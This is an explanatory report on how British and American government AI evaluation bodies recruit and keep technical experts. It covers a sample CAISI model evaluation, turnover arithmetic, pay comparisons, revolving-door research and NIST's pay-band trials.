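# How government AI evaluation bodies keep technical experts: career ladders, fixed terms, secondments and pay

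## What AI evaluators do and how government careers are built

Government AI evaluation bodies test advanced AI systems to learn what they can do and what harm they could help people cause. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has run such tests since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US national measurement laboratory. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and has called itself CAISSI since autumn 2026. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten countries besides Britain with such a body.

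Companies voluntarily give AISI and CAISI access to their unreleased models. In return, they get confidential results that they can use to improve their safeguards, as NIST (2026) explained in a March briefing to its advisers. Evaluation bodies have little to offer unless their staff can produce useful results, and the companies want to hire the people who can.

### One evaluation, step by step

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later.

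The work began with machine learning engineering. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. It ran a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. Compression or a wrong setting can make a model less capable, so the team re-ran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and checked that the results matched. For mathematics, the team used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it, so an evaluator who missed the prompt would have underestimated the model.

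Evaluators also design the experiments. CAISI tested American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, and tested the public versions to measure how well the safeguards worked. It also had to guard against contamination, which happens when questions from a public test leak into a model's training data. CAISI had written a private software test, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the American company Anthropic. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. By CAISI's measurement, the Chinese model was well behind even the older Opus 4.6.

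Scores from different tests do not add up to anything by themselves. CAISI combined them with item response theory, a method from the statistics of school examinations that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

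When a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 15 benchmarks and scaled the result so that 400 extra points of capability multiply the odds of success by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it about ten times in eleven if it were 400 points stronger. Because the formula gives each model a single number, it assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. That assumption fails for a model trained heavily on hacking and lightly on chemistry. CAISI reduced this problem by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks, and the two scales gave somewhat different results. GLM-5.2 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall and with Opus 4.6 of February 2026 on cyber.

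None of this helps much without people who know the subject being tested. CAISI measured hacking ability partly with ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each milestone between crashing the program and making it run the attacker's own code. Later in July the British and American bodies ran the same benchmark on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which scored 32 per cent. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached the last and most dangerous milestone on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on 20 on average. It takes someone who has written exploits to know that this result matters more than the overall score.

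The tests of safeguards needed similar judgement. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking questions but none of ten long tasks that involved building an exploit. An evaluator who had stopped at the questions would have called the model fairly safe. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but the benchmark measures only willingness and detail, so a biologist has to judge whether a detailed answer would work.

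### What technical depth means

An evaluation body has technical depth when its own staff can design, run and criticise a test, and when enough of them have worked there for several years and remember why earlier tests were designed as they were. The work of criticising a test is easy to underrate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that in 2026 estimated the cost of CAISI's work, pointed out that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's output to learn whether the model solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

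Staff memory also helps explain small discrepancies between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in the report of 8 July and 24 per cent in the Kimi K3 report of 23 July, with no explanation of the difference. It may come from a change of set-up, and it may be trivial. Someone who worked on both reports would know, but if that person has left, the next team has to guess.

How many such people a body needs in the long run depends on how quickly tests become outdated. IFP expects that evaluations, once built, can run for many years before they need major changes, so a body could hire most of its engineers early and move them to other work later. The British institute has had to change its tests more often. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute has moved since 2023 from questioning models in a chat window to staged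 hacking puzzles, and then to simulated attacks on whole networks. No model could solve its expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but about a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time. The same model was the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and by late July 2026 four released models and Kimi K3 had also finished it. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), found that tests across the field that were meant to last for years stopped being useful within months. On this evidence, IFP is too optimistic, at least about cyber tests, and a body needs test builders all the time.

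It is still debatable whether evaluation bodies need to keep the same experts over time. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a report on bringing experts into the US government during an AI emergency, observes that the most current knowledge usually sits with people at the technological frontier, most of them outside government. Someone who spends ten years in a public laboratory may remember every old test but know little about the newest models. LawAI was writing about crises and accepts that permanent staff matter too. But any career structure for evaluators has to trade institutional memory against current knowledge, and the alternatives described below strike that balance very differently.

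### The ordinary career, and where it loses specialists

Most civil services tie pay to the post. The General Schedule, the standard pay system for white-collar staff in the US federal government, has 15 grades with ten steps in each. Staff move up the steps mainly through length of service, and move up a grade when they are promoted to a job at that grade. Jobs in the upper grades usually involve managing people and budgets.

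Government can lose a specialist at several points. The first is during hiring, because the federal process typically takes months, according to LawAI, and a good candidate will have other offers. CAISI gets around this with direct-hire authority, which lets it recruit qualified people in shortage occupations without ranking them against each other. Some years later, the specialist reaches the highest grade that purely technical work can justify and must manage, stay at that grade, or leave. Moving into management is a loss too, because the unit's best test designer then spends the week on budgets and appraisals. Pay is also capped, and IFP put the top step of grade 15 in Washington at $195,200 in 2025.

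The federal pay ceiling looks low next to company pay. CAISI's *Apply on USAJobs*, a notice of December 2025, offered an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco $120,579 to $195,200 a year to design and analyse evaluations. The top figure is the General Schedule maximum. Two months later, a post on the team that assesses leading models offered $121,785 to $197,200, according to a reposted copy of NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, a 2026 advertisement, offered salaries of $320,000 to $850,000 for people in San Francisco to measure AI systems' hacking abilities and build defences against them. Anthropic offered the same range for a related post, *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*.

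CAISI's highest advertised pay is about 62 per cent of Anthropic's lowest, and Anthropic's highest is 4.3 times CAISI's. These are advertised ranges from one company and one agency, and outsiders don't know where in these ranges actual pay falls. The jobs overlap, but Anthropic also wants its recruits to build defensive tools. Anthropic's staff seem to receive shares too, since the company offers to match donations of equity. Shares would widen the gap, and federal benefits would narrow it a little.

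Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government for less than the private sector pays. But the size of the pay gap limits what any pay reform can achieve. LawAI judged that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost more than federal budgets could cover, and that existing pay ceilings probably rule it out anyway.

### Four alternatives

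A dual ladder has two promotion tracks, one for managers and one for specialists who keep doing technical work, with equal grades and pay at each level. A microbiologist who writes biology tests could reach the same grade as the head of a ten-person team without ever supervising anybody. Whether specialists can reach the top level depends on how its requirements are worded, as two CAISI job notices show. For the highest pay band on its Agent Security team, CAISI accepts advanced expertise in a single field, such as attacks on machine learning systems. For the same band on its Frontier Assessment team, it also requires experience leading technical teams and projects, so a gifted test designer who has never led anyone could qualify for the Agent Security post but not this one.

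A term appointment is a government job with a fixed end date. CAISI's Frontier Assessment post is one, and the centre may extend it for up to four years without a new competition. Someone who took such a job in early 2026 would have to win another post or leave by about 2030, and might by then be the only person who remembers how the 2026 tests came about. Agencies like term appointments because they can hire for the skills they need now without committing for decades. Candidates from industry may also find it easier to accept a four-year job than a career in government.

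In a secondment, one employer lends a person to another, and both expect the person to return. A US university can lend a cyber security researcher to CAISI for two years under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, keep the researcher on its payroll, and have the government cover some or all of the salary. Americans often call people who serve in an agency this way for a few years "rotators". Secondment partly avoids the pay ceiling and brings in fresh knowledge, which is LawAI's concern. The Act covers universities, state and local governments and non-profit organisations, but not commercial companies, which have much of the newest expertise. Even if the Act covered them, an engineer lent by an AI company would be testing either the employer's product or a competitor's. IFP considers these loans a stopgap that could not staff even a minimal CAISI.

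Pay flexibility means loosening the link between grade and salary, through pay bands, allowances or exemptions. A pay band merges several narrow grades into one wide range and lets managers set pay within it, as NIST does, so an engineer can get a large rise without changing posts. An allowance is an extra payment for scarce skills, added to the standard salary. UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* tells applicants to expect a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which they may spend as they like, though the institute calculates its pension contribution from the base salary alone. An exemption takes certain posts outside the normal pay rules. IFP wants CAISI to use exemptions for its senior researchers and team leaders, and names special categories for senior scientific and technical posts that already allow pay above the grade 15 limit. If a band stops at the General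 Schedule maximum, only an exemption or an allowance can raise pay above it, which matters for the comparison with Anthropic.

### How to tell whether people stay

The usual measure of retention is the turnover rate, the number of people who leave in a year divided by the average number employed. If 4 people leave a unit of 40 in a year, turnover is 10 per cent. Average length of service is a second measure, but it is misleading for young organisations. A body that doubles its staff will have a short average even if nobody has left, and nobody at AISI in late 2026 can have much more than three years' service there.

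Vacancies can also be a sign that a unit is failing to replace staff who leave, but an organisation may have none because it has stopped recruiting. On its careers page, as updated on 30 September 2026, CAISI listed six teams and stated that none was hiring, which does not show whether their staff are staying.

Turnover among high performers is the most useful measure and the hardest to get. In a unit of 40 people, for example, 8 might be able to design and criticise a test, while the other 32 run tests that those 8 have built. If 3 of the 8 leave in a year and nobody else does, the unit reports turnover of 7.5 per cent, which most employers would welcome, but it has lost 37.5 per cent of its test designers. If it hires three new graduates the following month, its headcount and vacancy figures will show no problem.

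Stronger evaluators are likely to leave at a higher rate because they have more to gain by going. Pay that follows grade gives two colleagues on the same grade much the same salary, however different their work, while outside employers offer more to the better evaluator. Measuring the effect takes reliable performance ratings, which many agencies lack because managers rate nearly everyone highly. It also takes more staff than an AI evaluation body has, since one resignation in a group of 8 moves the departure rate by 12.5 percentage points. Even a good figure for high performers leaves out the test designer who accepted promotion and now manages the budget, because that person still counts as staff.

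## The arithmetic of turnover and statistical studies of who leaves

Take a team in which a fixed share *q* of the staff leaves every year and a new person fills each empty post at once. The holder of any post has at least *k* years of service only if nobody has left that post in the past *k* years. The chance of no exit in one year is 1 − q, so over *k* years it is

(1 − q)ᵏ.

Once the team has existed for longer than *k* years, this is also the share of its staff with at least *k* years' service. A new recruit stays 1/q years on average.

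| Yearly exit rate | Average stay | Share with 3+ years | Share with 5+ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 73% | 59% |
| 25% | 4 years | 42% | 24% |
| 40% | 2.5 years | 22% | 8% |
| Everyone serves a two-year term | 2 years | 0% | 0% |

A team on two-year terms replaces half its staff every year. If half the staff instead left at random each year, 12.5 per cent of each intake would still be there after three years. A two-year limit leaves none, because it also removes the people who want to stay.

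Most evaluation bodies mix permanent and temporary staff. Suppose that 12 of 30 posts are permanent, with an exit rate of 8 per cent a year, and people on two-year terms hold the other 18. About 31 per cent of the team, all of them permanent staff, would have at least three years' service. Halving the exit rate of the permanent staff would raise that share only to 35 per cent. Lengthening the terms from two years to four, with staggered start dates and no early leavers, would raise it to 46 per cent, because a quarter of the term staff would then be in their fourth year. In a body like this, longer terms would therefore raise the share of experienced staff more than any improvement in retaining permanent staff.

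Growth also lowers the share of experienced staff. If a share *q* of staff leave each year and headcount rises by a share *g*, the long-run share with more than *k* years' service is ((1 − q) / (1 + g))ᵏ. In a team with 10 per cent turnover that grows by a quarter every year, 37 per cent of staff have served more than three years, about half the share in a team of constant size.

The formula's most serious fault is that it treats all staff alike. Suppose that 6 people in a team of 30 design the tests, and that 30 per cent of them leave each year, compared with 5 per cent of the other 24. Turnover for the whole team is 10 per cent. In the long run, about 75 per cent of the staff have at least three years' service, which is slightly more than the formula predicts. Only two of the six designers have been there that long.

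Agencies also take time to fill posts. If people stay four years on average and the agency needs six months to replace each of them, every post is empty for a ninth of the time. The formula also ignores skill on arrival. It counts an engineer who has built models at an AI company for five years as a beginner, though that engineer may be the most useful person on the team within a month. And it assumes that knowledge stays useful, which is doubtful when tests become outdated so quickly. Still, the arithmetic is good for ruling things out. For example, a body that loses 40 per cent of its staff every year cannot have a mostly experienced team unless it hires people who learned the work elsewhere.

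### Who accepts lower pay

Turnover rates reflect many individual choices between a government job and a company job. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) presents a simple model of that choice. A company would pay an official *m* times the government salary, but the official would lose non-monetary benefits such as prestige or a sense of purpose, and so discounts the company's offer by a factor δ. The company job is then worth m × δ times the government one, and the official prefers government as long as m × δ is below 1. Offers arrive at random, so an official who would rather leave may stay for years without receiving one.

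*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) is one of the few attempts to put a price on a job's non-pay benefits, in this case biologists' freedom to publish. Stern surveyed biologists, most of them postdoctoral researchers, who were finishing a job search in 1998 and 1999. In theory, the freedom to publish could either lower or raise pay. Scientists who enjoy taking part in open science should accept lower pay for it, but a company that lets its staff publish may also hear of discoveries sooner, become more productive and share the gains through higher pay.

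Stern limited his sample to the 66 people who had received more than one research offer, 166 offers in all. Across different people, jobs that allowed publishing paid about the same as jobs that did not, but among offers made to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25 per cent less. The results differ because the ablest scientists attract offers with both high pay and more freedom, so comparing different people hides the pay that scientists give up for that freedom. Anyone who compares average salaries in government and industry and concludes that public scientists give up little makes the same mistake.

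The estimate is less reliable than its fame suggests, because over 90 per cent of the offers allowed publishing and it therefore rests on the few that did not. It also shrank and became only marginally statistically significant when Stern left out university jobs. If it does hold for AI evaluators, δ is about 0.75. A salary of $197,200, the highest that CAISI advertised in early 2026, would then match a company offer of up to about $263,000. Anthropic's advertised range for comparable work started at $320,000.

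A reasonable objection to this sum is that an evaluation body needs only dozens or hundreds of people, so it can look for those who care far more about the work than the typical biologist cares about publishing. But evaluators cannot count on the freedom to publish, whose value Stern estimated, because some of their results are confidential between the government and the company. Their reward has to come from public purpose or early access to unreleased models, and Stern's survey covers neither.

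Differences in outside pay between fields hurt retention more under a single salary scale. Suppose an agency pays every specialist in a grade $150,000, and each of them values company pay at three-quarters of its face value. A survey statistician with an outside offer of $180,000 values it at $135,000 and stays. A machine learning engineer with an offer of $400,000 values it at $300,000 and leaves. A 10 per cent raise for everyone would cost the agency $15,000 per specialist and change neither decision.

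### Regulators with outside offers

Bank supervision resembles AI evaluation more than most government work does, because the companies being examined also compete to hire the examiners. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tracks moves between regulators and private employers from 1988 to 2013. It uses 34,064 CVs, collected from a professional networking site, of people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, the other federal bank regulators or a state banking department.

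Staff with a master's degree, a law degree or a doctorate stayed about two years less than colleagues without one, in a workforce whose median stay was six years. A straight-line trend fitted across all the years shows the share of recruits who stayed three years or more falling from about 88 per cent for those who started in 1988 to about 64 per cent for those who started in 2008. By the formula above, these shares imply that the yearly exit rate rose from about 4 per cent to about 14 per cent.

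The CVs may distort the trend, because a person writing one in 2013 may leave out an eighteen-month job from 1989, which would make the early recruits seem to have stayed longer than they did. CVs also don't show who was good at the job. Lucca and colleagues use degrees as a stand-in for talent, but a bank may simply value a law degree more than a regulator does. In federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011, people with more years of education left at very slightly lower rates than others in the same agency and occupation. So education does not by itself drive people out of government. Highly educated staff leave sooner where employers in a related industry want their knowledge.

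Turnover at a public body also depends on how well the industry that recruits its staff is doing. Before the financial crisis, 3 to 3.5 per cent of bank regulators' staff usually left for private employers each year. That rate fell by about 1.35 percentage points around recessions and rose again when banks prospered. Highly educated staff were no more sensitive to the cycle than anyone else. The AI evaluation bodies have existed only during an AI boom, so their early turnover figures probably come from the worst part of the cycle for keeping staff.

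Lucca and colleagues also found that people left regulation somewhat more often in periods of heavy enforcement, and joined it much more often. They interpret this as schooling, in which people join to learn complicated rules and later sell that knowledge to banks. They call the test naive in some respects, and it does not rule out favours between regulators and banks. The schooling account is plausible for an evaluation body, because companies such as Anthropic recruit for much the same skills. Training good testers therefore also raises the pay they can command.

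The pattern also appears outside American banking. Incerti (2025), in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, traced the first jobs that Japanese civil servants took after leaving government, and found that high-ranking officials from the elite economic ministries were more likely than others to join companies.

### Limits on later employment

Governments often restrict what officials may do after they leave, which lowers the value of an outside offer. Tighter restrictions might encourage officials to stay, or deter people from joining. Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied a US rule that bars senior officials for one year from contacting their former agency on behalf of anyone else, and from advising foreign governments and similar clients. The rule applies once basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. If officials care about their outside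 job prospects, we would expect some to arrange to be paid just under it.

The researchers used 21.9 million yearly payroll records from 2004 to 2021. For each agency, they fitted a smooth curve to salaries away from the threshold to estimate how many people should have earned amounts close to it. In 33 agencies, more people than expected earned just below the threshold and fewer earned just above it. They estimate that 49 per cent of the affected staff in those agencies held their pay down, giving up about $6,400 a year, or 7.4 per cent of average salary. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its salaries began to cluster below the threshold only after that, which suggests the rule caused the clustering. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found the same behaviour among US congressional staff after a 2007 law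 attached a similar limit to a salary threshold.

This is strong evidence that officials think about their next job while still in government, but much weaker evidence on how many would leave under a different rule. To estimate that, Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a simulation. In it, extending the ban from one year to two cut the supply of people willing to work in government by only 0.13 per cent, and scrapping the ban raised recruitment by only 0.2 per cent. But the simulation assumes that job offers reach everyone equally often, whatever their talent, which would not be true of AI specialists.

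Such a ban would restrict AI evaluators less than financial regulators. Much of a former financial regulator's value to an employer lies in dealing with the old agency, which the rule forbids, whereas a former evaluator can build tests for a company without contacting CAISI. The pay threshold for the ban matters more. It is based on basic pay, without the supplement for expensive cities, and the top of the General Schedule is more than $20,000 below it. The ban would therefore not cover an evaluator on ordinary federal pay, but it could cover one on a special salary of the kind IFP wants for CAISI's senior researchers. A raise meant to keep these people could then slightly restrict their work after they leave.

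### Changes of government

Staff may also leave because they dislike what a new government wants from them. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registration files to identify the party affiliation of almost two million people. Political appointees changed with the president. In the career civil service, the share of Democrats hardly changed across four presidencies, and party made no detectable difference to career progress.

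Earlier research found that more of the most senior career officials left after a change of president, and the two results are compatible. In records for 1988 to 2011, 7.7 per cent of career senior executives left in an ordinary year and 9.3 per cent in the first year of a new presidency. That is about 110 extra departures from a corps of 7,000, too few to alter the political make-up of the whole service. Among staff in grades 13 to 15, whose pay roughly matches that of CAISI's research posts, the exit rate fell in that first year by 0.4 percentage points from its usual 4.4 per cent, possibly because departures higher up opened promotions worth waiting for.

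Turnover figures do not show whether the officials who stay perform worse. Spenkuch and colleagues followed more than 15,000 procurement officers, who oversee government contracts, and compared each officer's results under presidents of their own party and of the other party. Cost overruns were higher under the other party by about 1 per cent of the contract's initial value, or about 6 per cent of the average overrun. The officers' workloads and types of contract did not change. Surveys of federal staff found less effort and a weaker sense of mission among those out of step with the White House. The researchers therefore suspect that low morale explains the higher overruns, but the survey evidence is only suggestive.

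Evaluators rely on judgement at least as much as procurement officers do, and nobody audits a test report the way an accountant audits a contract. If a new minister shifted a body from safety testing to promoting industry, its best people might stay but read fewer of the transcripts. Turnover would then remain low even though they were doing less careful work.

### The federal exits of 2025

These studies describe a US civil service in which few people left because of political change. In 2025 the second Trump administration set out to shrink it. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel office, said in its statement *Last Year's Workforce Reductions Were Real* that more than 300,000 people left that year. About half used the deferred resignation programme. GAO, the congressional audit office, explains that staff who agreed to go by 30 September were on paid leave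 until then. Pew Research Center (2026) found the workforce about 10 per cent smaller in December 2025 than a year earlier.

beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs* quotes an analysis by the journal *Science*, which counted 10,109 departures among people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health, 14 per cent of all such staff. The same analysis counted 335,192 departures overall, which is also about 14 or 15 per cent of a civilian workforce of roughly 2.3 million. People with doctorates seem to have left at about the same rate as everyone else.

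The failure to replace them was more unusual. At the 14 research agencies that *Science* examined, departures outnumbered hires by 11 to 1. NIST was among the agencies that shrank, losing more than 700 people according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Under a hiring freeze, the share of long-serving staff can rise even as their number falls, because no newcomers join. Their number is therefore a better guide than their share when applying the formula to the 2025 figures.

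Elsewhere agencies did hire, but headcount doesn't measure the experience they lost. Government Executive (2026) reports an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, which found that by June 2026 agencies had hired nearly 20,600 people into the same units and occupations that deferred resigners had left. Among consumer safety inspectors, 155 took the deferred resignation offer and agencies later hired 155. On average the replacements came in 1.4 grades lower, and about 63 per cent had never worked for the federal government, according to MeriTalk's account of the same analysis. Agencies hired more than 8,600 of the replacements before the leavers' service had formally ended, but many leavers were already at home on paid leave, so there was often little chance of a handover.

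OPM denies that this was waste, arguing that the administration was reshaping the workforce and that agencies always have some posts to fill. Both sides could be right about the numbers. Hiring a replacement at a lower grade saves money, and in some jobs a newcomer learns quickly, but in others, such as test design, the lost years of experience matter most.

Politics again had little effect on who left. Fenizia and Makridis used a Gallup survey panel and a comparison group to estimate the effect of the 2025 reforms. Engagement and job satisfaction fell, and job searching rose temporarily. Democrats and independents reacted much more strongly than Republicans, but the researchers found no partisan difference in exits. As in the earlier work on procurement officers, unhappy people mostly stayed.

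Bogardus (2026), in *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit*, reports that GAO found a higher departure rate among probationary employees than in the workforce as a whole. Probationary employees have few protections against dismissal, and they make up an unusually large share of staff at an AI evaluation body founded in 2023 or later. The official data class most departures of scientists as voluntary, but the Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* argues that many resigned because they feared dismissal or disagreed with the administration. A resignation code does not show whether someone left for a better job or to avoid being dismissed.

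### Whether the best people left

Evaluation bodies are too small to detect the small effects on turnover that large datasets can reveal. Suppose the true yearly exit rate in a team of 30 is 10 per cent. In about one year in fourteen, six or more people will leave by chance alone, and turnover will appear to be at least 20 per cent. If the true rate is 20 per cent, three people or fewer will leave in about one year in eight, and turnover will appear to be 10 per cent or less. A director who changes the pay system can therefore learn almost nothing about its effect from the next year's resignations.

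The large datasets cover grade, salary, occupation, education and bonuses, but contain little about any one person's work. The records that Spenkuch and colleagues used also leave out staff in some sensitive departments, and after mid-2014 they carry no personal identifier, so the researchers had to match people by name and education. Some employers do keep useful performance ratings, and RAND's study of the US defence acquisition workforce uses such measures.

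Kalmenovitz and colleagues come closest to answering the question for the whole government. Officials who kept their pay just under the threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues and were more likely to leave. This suggests that people with good outside prospects are better than average at their jobs. But managers base promotions and bonuses on the work they can see, and many agencies give them for managing. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, someone had to notice that the mathematics scores depended on one recommended prompt. That person would have the same grade and occupation code in personnel records as a colleague who ran the test without the prompt.

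## Trials of new pay and promotion rules at US government laboratories

Managers at some US government laboratories score every employee's work each year and base pay rises on the scores. Their records therefore include a measure of how well each person does the job, which ordinary federal personnel data lack. The practice began in demonstration projects, trials that let an agency set aside parts of personnel law for some of its staff. Congress created them in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 to learn whether changing particular rules would improve civil service management. By early 2004 OPM, the central personnel office, had approved 17 projects, 12 of them with performance pay, according to GAO's *Human Capital* (2004).

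The law requires an evaluation of every project. OPM described the usual method in *Demonstration Projects and Alternative Personnel Systems*, a review from around 2001. Evaluators compare the trial site with a similar site under ordinary rules, collect data from before the change, and survey and interview staff throughout the project. OPM also requires the evaluators to be independent. The method is a quasi-experiment because staff are not randomly assigned to the trial site.

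Write T for turnover at the trial site and C for turnover at the comparison site, with 0 for the period before the change and 1 for the period after it. The estimated effect of the new rules is

(T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

If turnover falls from 10 to 7 per cent at the trial site and from 10 to 8 per cent at the comparison site, the new rules are estimated to have cut turnover by one percentage point. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that affected both sites, such as a recession. This works only if turnover at both sites would have changed by the same amount without the new rules, which nobody can check directly.

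These trials were large enough to detect changes that chance variation would hide in a small team. If the true exit rate is 8 per cent, chance typically moves the yearly figure by only 0.4 percentage points in a workforce of 5,000. Local events can still distort the results of a large trial. If a defence contractor opens an office nearby and hires a hundred of a laboratory's engineers, the loss looks like an effect of the new rules.

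### The Navy's laboratories, 1980

The Navy ran the first project at two sites in California, the Naval Weapons Center at China Lake and the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego. It sorted occupations into five career paths and merged the grades of the General Schedule into a few broad pay bands. Managers, instead of personnel specialists, decided which band a post belonged in. They could also negotiate starting salaries, and pay rises within a band now depended on performance ratings.

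OPM, which had approved the project, also evaluated it and published 14 reports. It concluded that the laboratories had become better at keeping high performers and that more low performers were leaving. OPM's review gives no turnover rates, so it does not show how large either change was.

Total turnover may not show the effect of new rules if fewer high performers and more low performers leave. For example, a laboratory of 1,000 people might have 250 high performers and 100 low performers. If the annual exit rate falls from 8 to 4 per cent among the high performers and rises from 10 to 20 per cent among the low performers, ten fewer high performers and ten more low performers leave each year. Total turnover is unchanged, but the laboratory has better staff.

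The project cost little. Over ten years, average salaries at the two laboratories rose 2 to 3 per cent more than at the comparison sites. Recruits started on higher pay but then progressed more slowly than under the General Schedule, where people start low and are promoted almost every year. *NIST Personnel Management Demonstration Project* (Cassady, 1991), a report by a member of NIST's personnel office, gives an earlier and higher OPM estimate of about 6 per cent over nine years. OPM attributed the extra cost to higher starting salaries, more money for performance rises and one-off payments when staff moved to the new system.

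OPM added that the comparison laboratories were by then no longer bound by some limits on senior grades and were promoting people faster, which had eliminated any real difference in salary costs. This weakens the trial as an experiment, because by the late 1980s the evaluators were comparing the new rules with a General Schedule whose rules managers had learned to get around. If faster promotion also helped the comparison laboratories to keep people, the trial understated what the new rules would achieve against an unreformed system, and probably understated what they would cost.

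In San Diego, 35 per cent of staff who answered a survey in 1981 favoured the project and 29 per cent did not. By 1989, 71 per cent favoured it and 11 per cent did not. Cassady takes this to mean that people grow comfortable with such a system as they gain experience of it, but staff turnover alone could explain the change. If 9 per cent of staff left each year, roughly the rate for the whole federal government at the time, fewer than half of the people employed in 1981 would still have been there in 1989. Everyone who joined in between knew the pay rules beforehand, and some of the people who hated them had presumably left.

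### Bands and Fellows at NIST, 1988

Congress chose NIST for the next trial because a House committee expected the institute's reputation to suffer under the ordinary personnel system. The new rules took effect on 1 January 1988 and covered 3,050 people. By July 1991 about 1,750 of the people covered were scientists and engineers, and 44 per cent of these had doctorates. This trial is the closest to AI evaluation because CAISI is part of NIST and recruits into the pay bands that came out of the trial.

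NIST created four career paths. The one for scientists and engineers had five bands:

| Band | Career stage |
|---|---|
| I | Student trainee |
| II | Developing researcher, where good graduates with a first degree enter |
| III | Independent researcher, where people with new doctorates enter |
| IV | Supervisor or senior expert |
| V | Manager or nationally recognised authority |

A graduate could reach the top in four levels, compared with eight on the General Schedule. From band IV upwards, NIST used a dual ladder, as many industrial laboratories do, so an expert could rise through bands IV and V without supervising anybody. NIST described each band by the difficulty of the work and the freedom from supervision that came with it.

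Above band V the two tracks separated completely. Managers could enter the Senior Executive Service, the corps of top federal managers, and scientists who did not manage could become NIST Fellows. Fellows held ST-3104 posts, which the government reserves for exceptional researchers above the highest ordinary grade. The whole government had 517 of these posts in 1991. NIST had 20, about one for every 90 of its scientists and engineers, and 87 senior executives.

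So NIST's technical ladder did lead to a top post, Fellow, but few people could hold it. The trial also provides no evidence on whether Fellowships keep people. Fellows formally belonged to the project, but its pay and appraisal rules did not apply to them, and the posts were not among the changes NIST was testing.

Supervisors at lower levels were also paid slightly more than other scientists of the same rank. A scientist who became a supervisor received an extra 3 per cent, and one who became head of a division received 3 per cent more. The ceiling of each pay band was 6 per cent higher for supervisors. NIST withdrew the supplement from anyone who returned to research. In a 1989 survey, 48 per cent of staff agreed that they did not have to become a supervisor to earn more, and 19 per cent disagreed.

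### How NIST set pay

NIST pooled the money for the General Schedule's automatic pay rises with the money it had spent on promotions between grades that now shared a band. Each division head then divided the division's pool according to performance.

Suppose ten scientists earn $150,000 each and share a pool of $36,000 a year for pay rises. Equal shares would be $3,600. A manager who ranks them might give the top three $7,000 each, the next four $3,000 and the last three $1,000. If the rankings stayed the same for five years, the top three would each earn $30,000 a year more than the bottom three. Performance pay can therefore keep some people and drive others away without costing more, because smaller rises for some fund larger rises for others.

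The method is less useful for keeping people who are already well paid. NIST divided each band into three intervals and allowed smaller rises in the higher ones. The maximum pay for non-supervisory staff was normally the top rate of the highest General Schedule grade in their band. A scientist who received rapid rises reached that maximum sooner, and the band could then no longer help to retain them.

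Under the first version of NIST's appraisal system, supervisors had to give everyone one of five labels. Staff who received "fully successful", the lowest of the three good ratings, took it as an insult, and many saw even "commendable" as a mark of mediocrity. From the 1991 appraisal year, NIST replaced the labels with a score out of 100, and anyone with an acceptable score was "eligible" for a pay rise.

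High scores also protected people from redundancy. Federal layoff rules favour long service, and NIST added ten years to a scientist's service for each of the last three appraisals that placed them in the top tenth of their peer group. A scientist with four years at NIST and three such appraisals would have counted as having 34 years. A pay pool cannot match an AI company's offer, but a rule like this costs nothing and would matter to a young evaluator who had watched the federal cuts of 2025.

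### Hiring, allowances and probation at NIST

Pay banding let managers offer a recruit any salary within the band. NIST's Polymers Division had spent a year looking for a chemical engineer who knew how to mould composite materials. It hired one for $47,000, although a company had offered the engineer $52,000. Under the old rules the division could have offered only $40,000, which was 23 per cent below the company's offer instead of 10 per cent.

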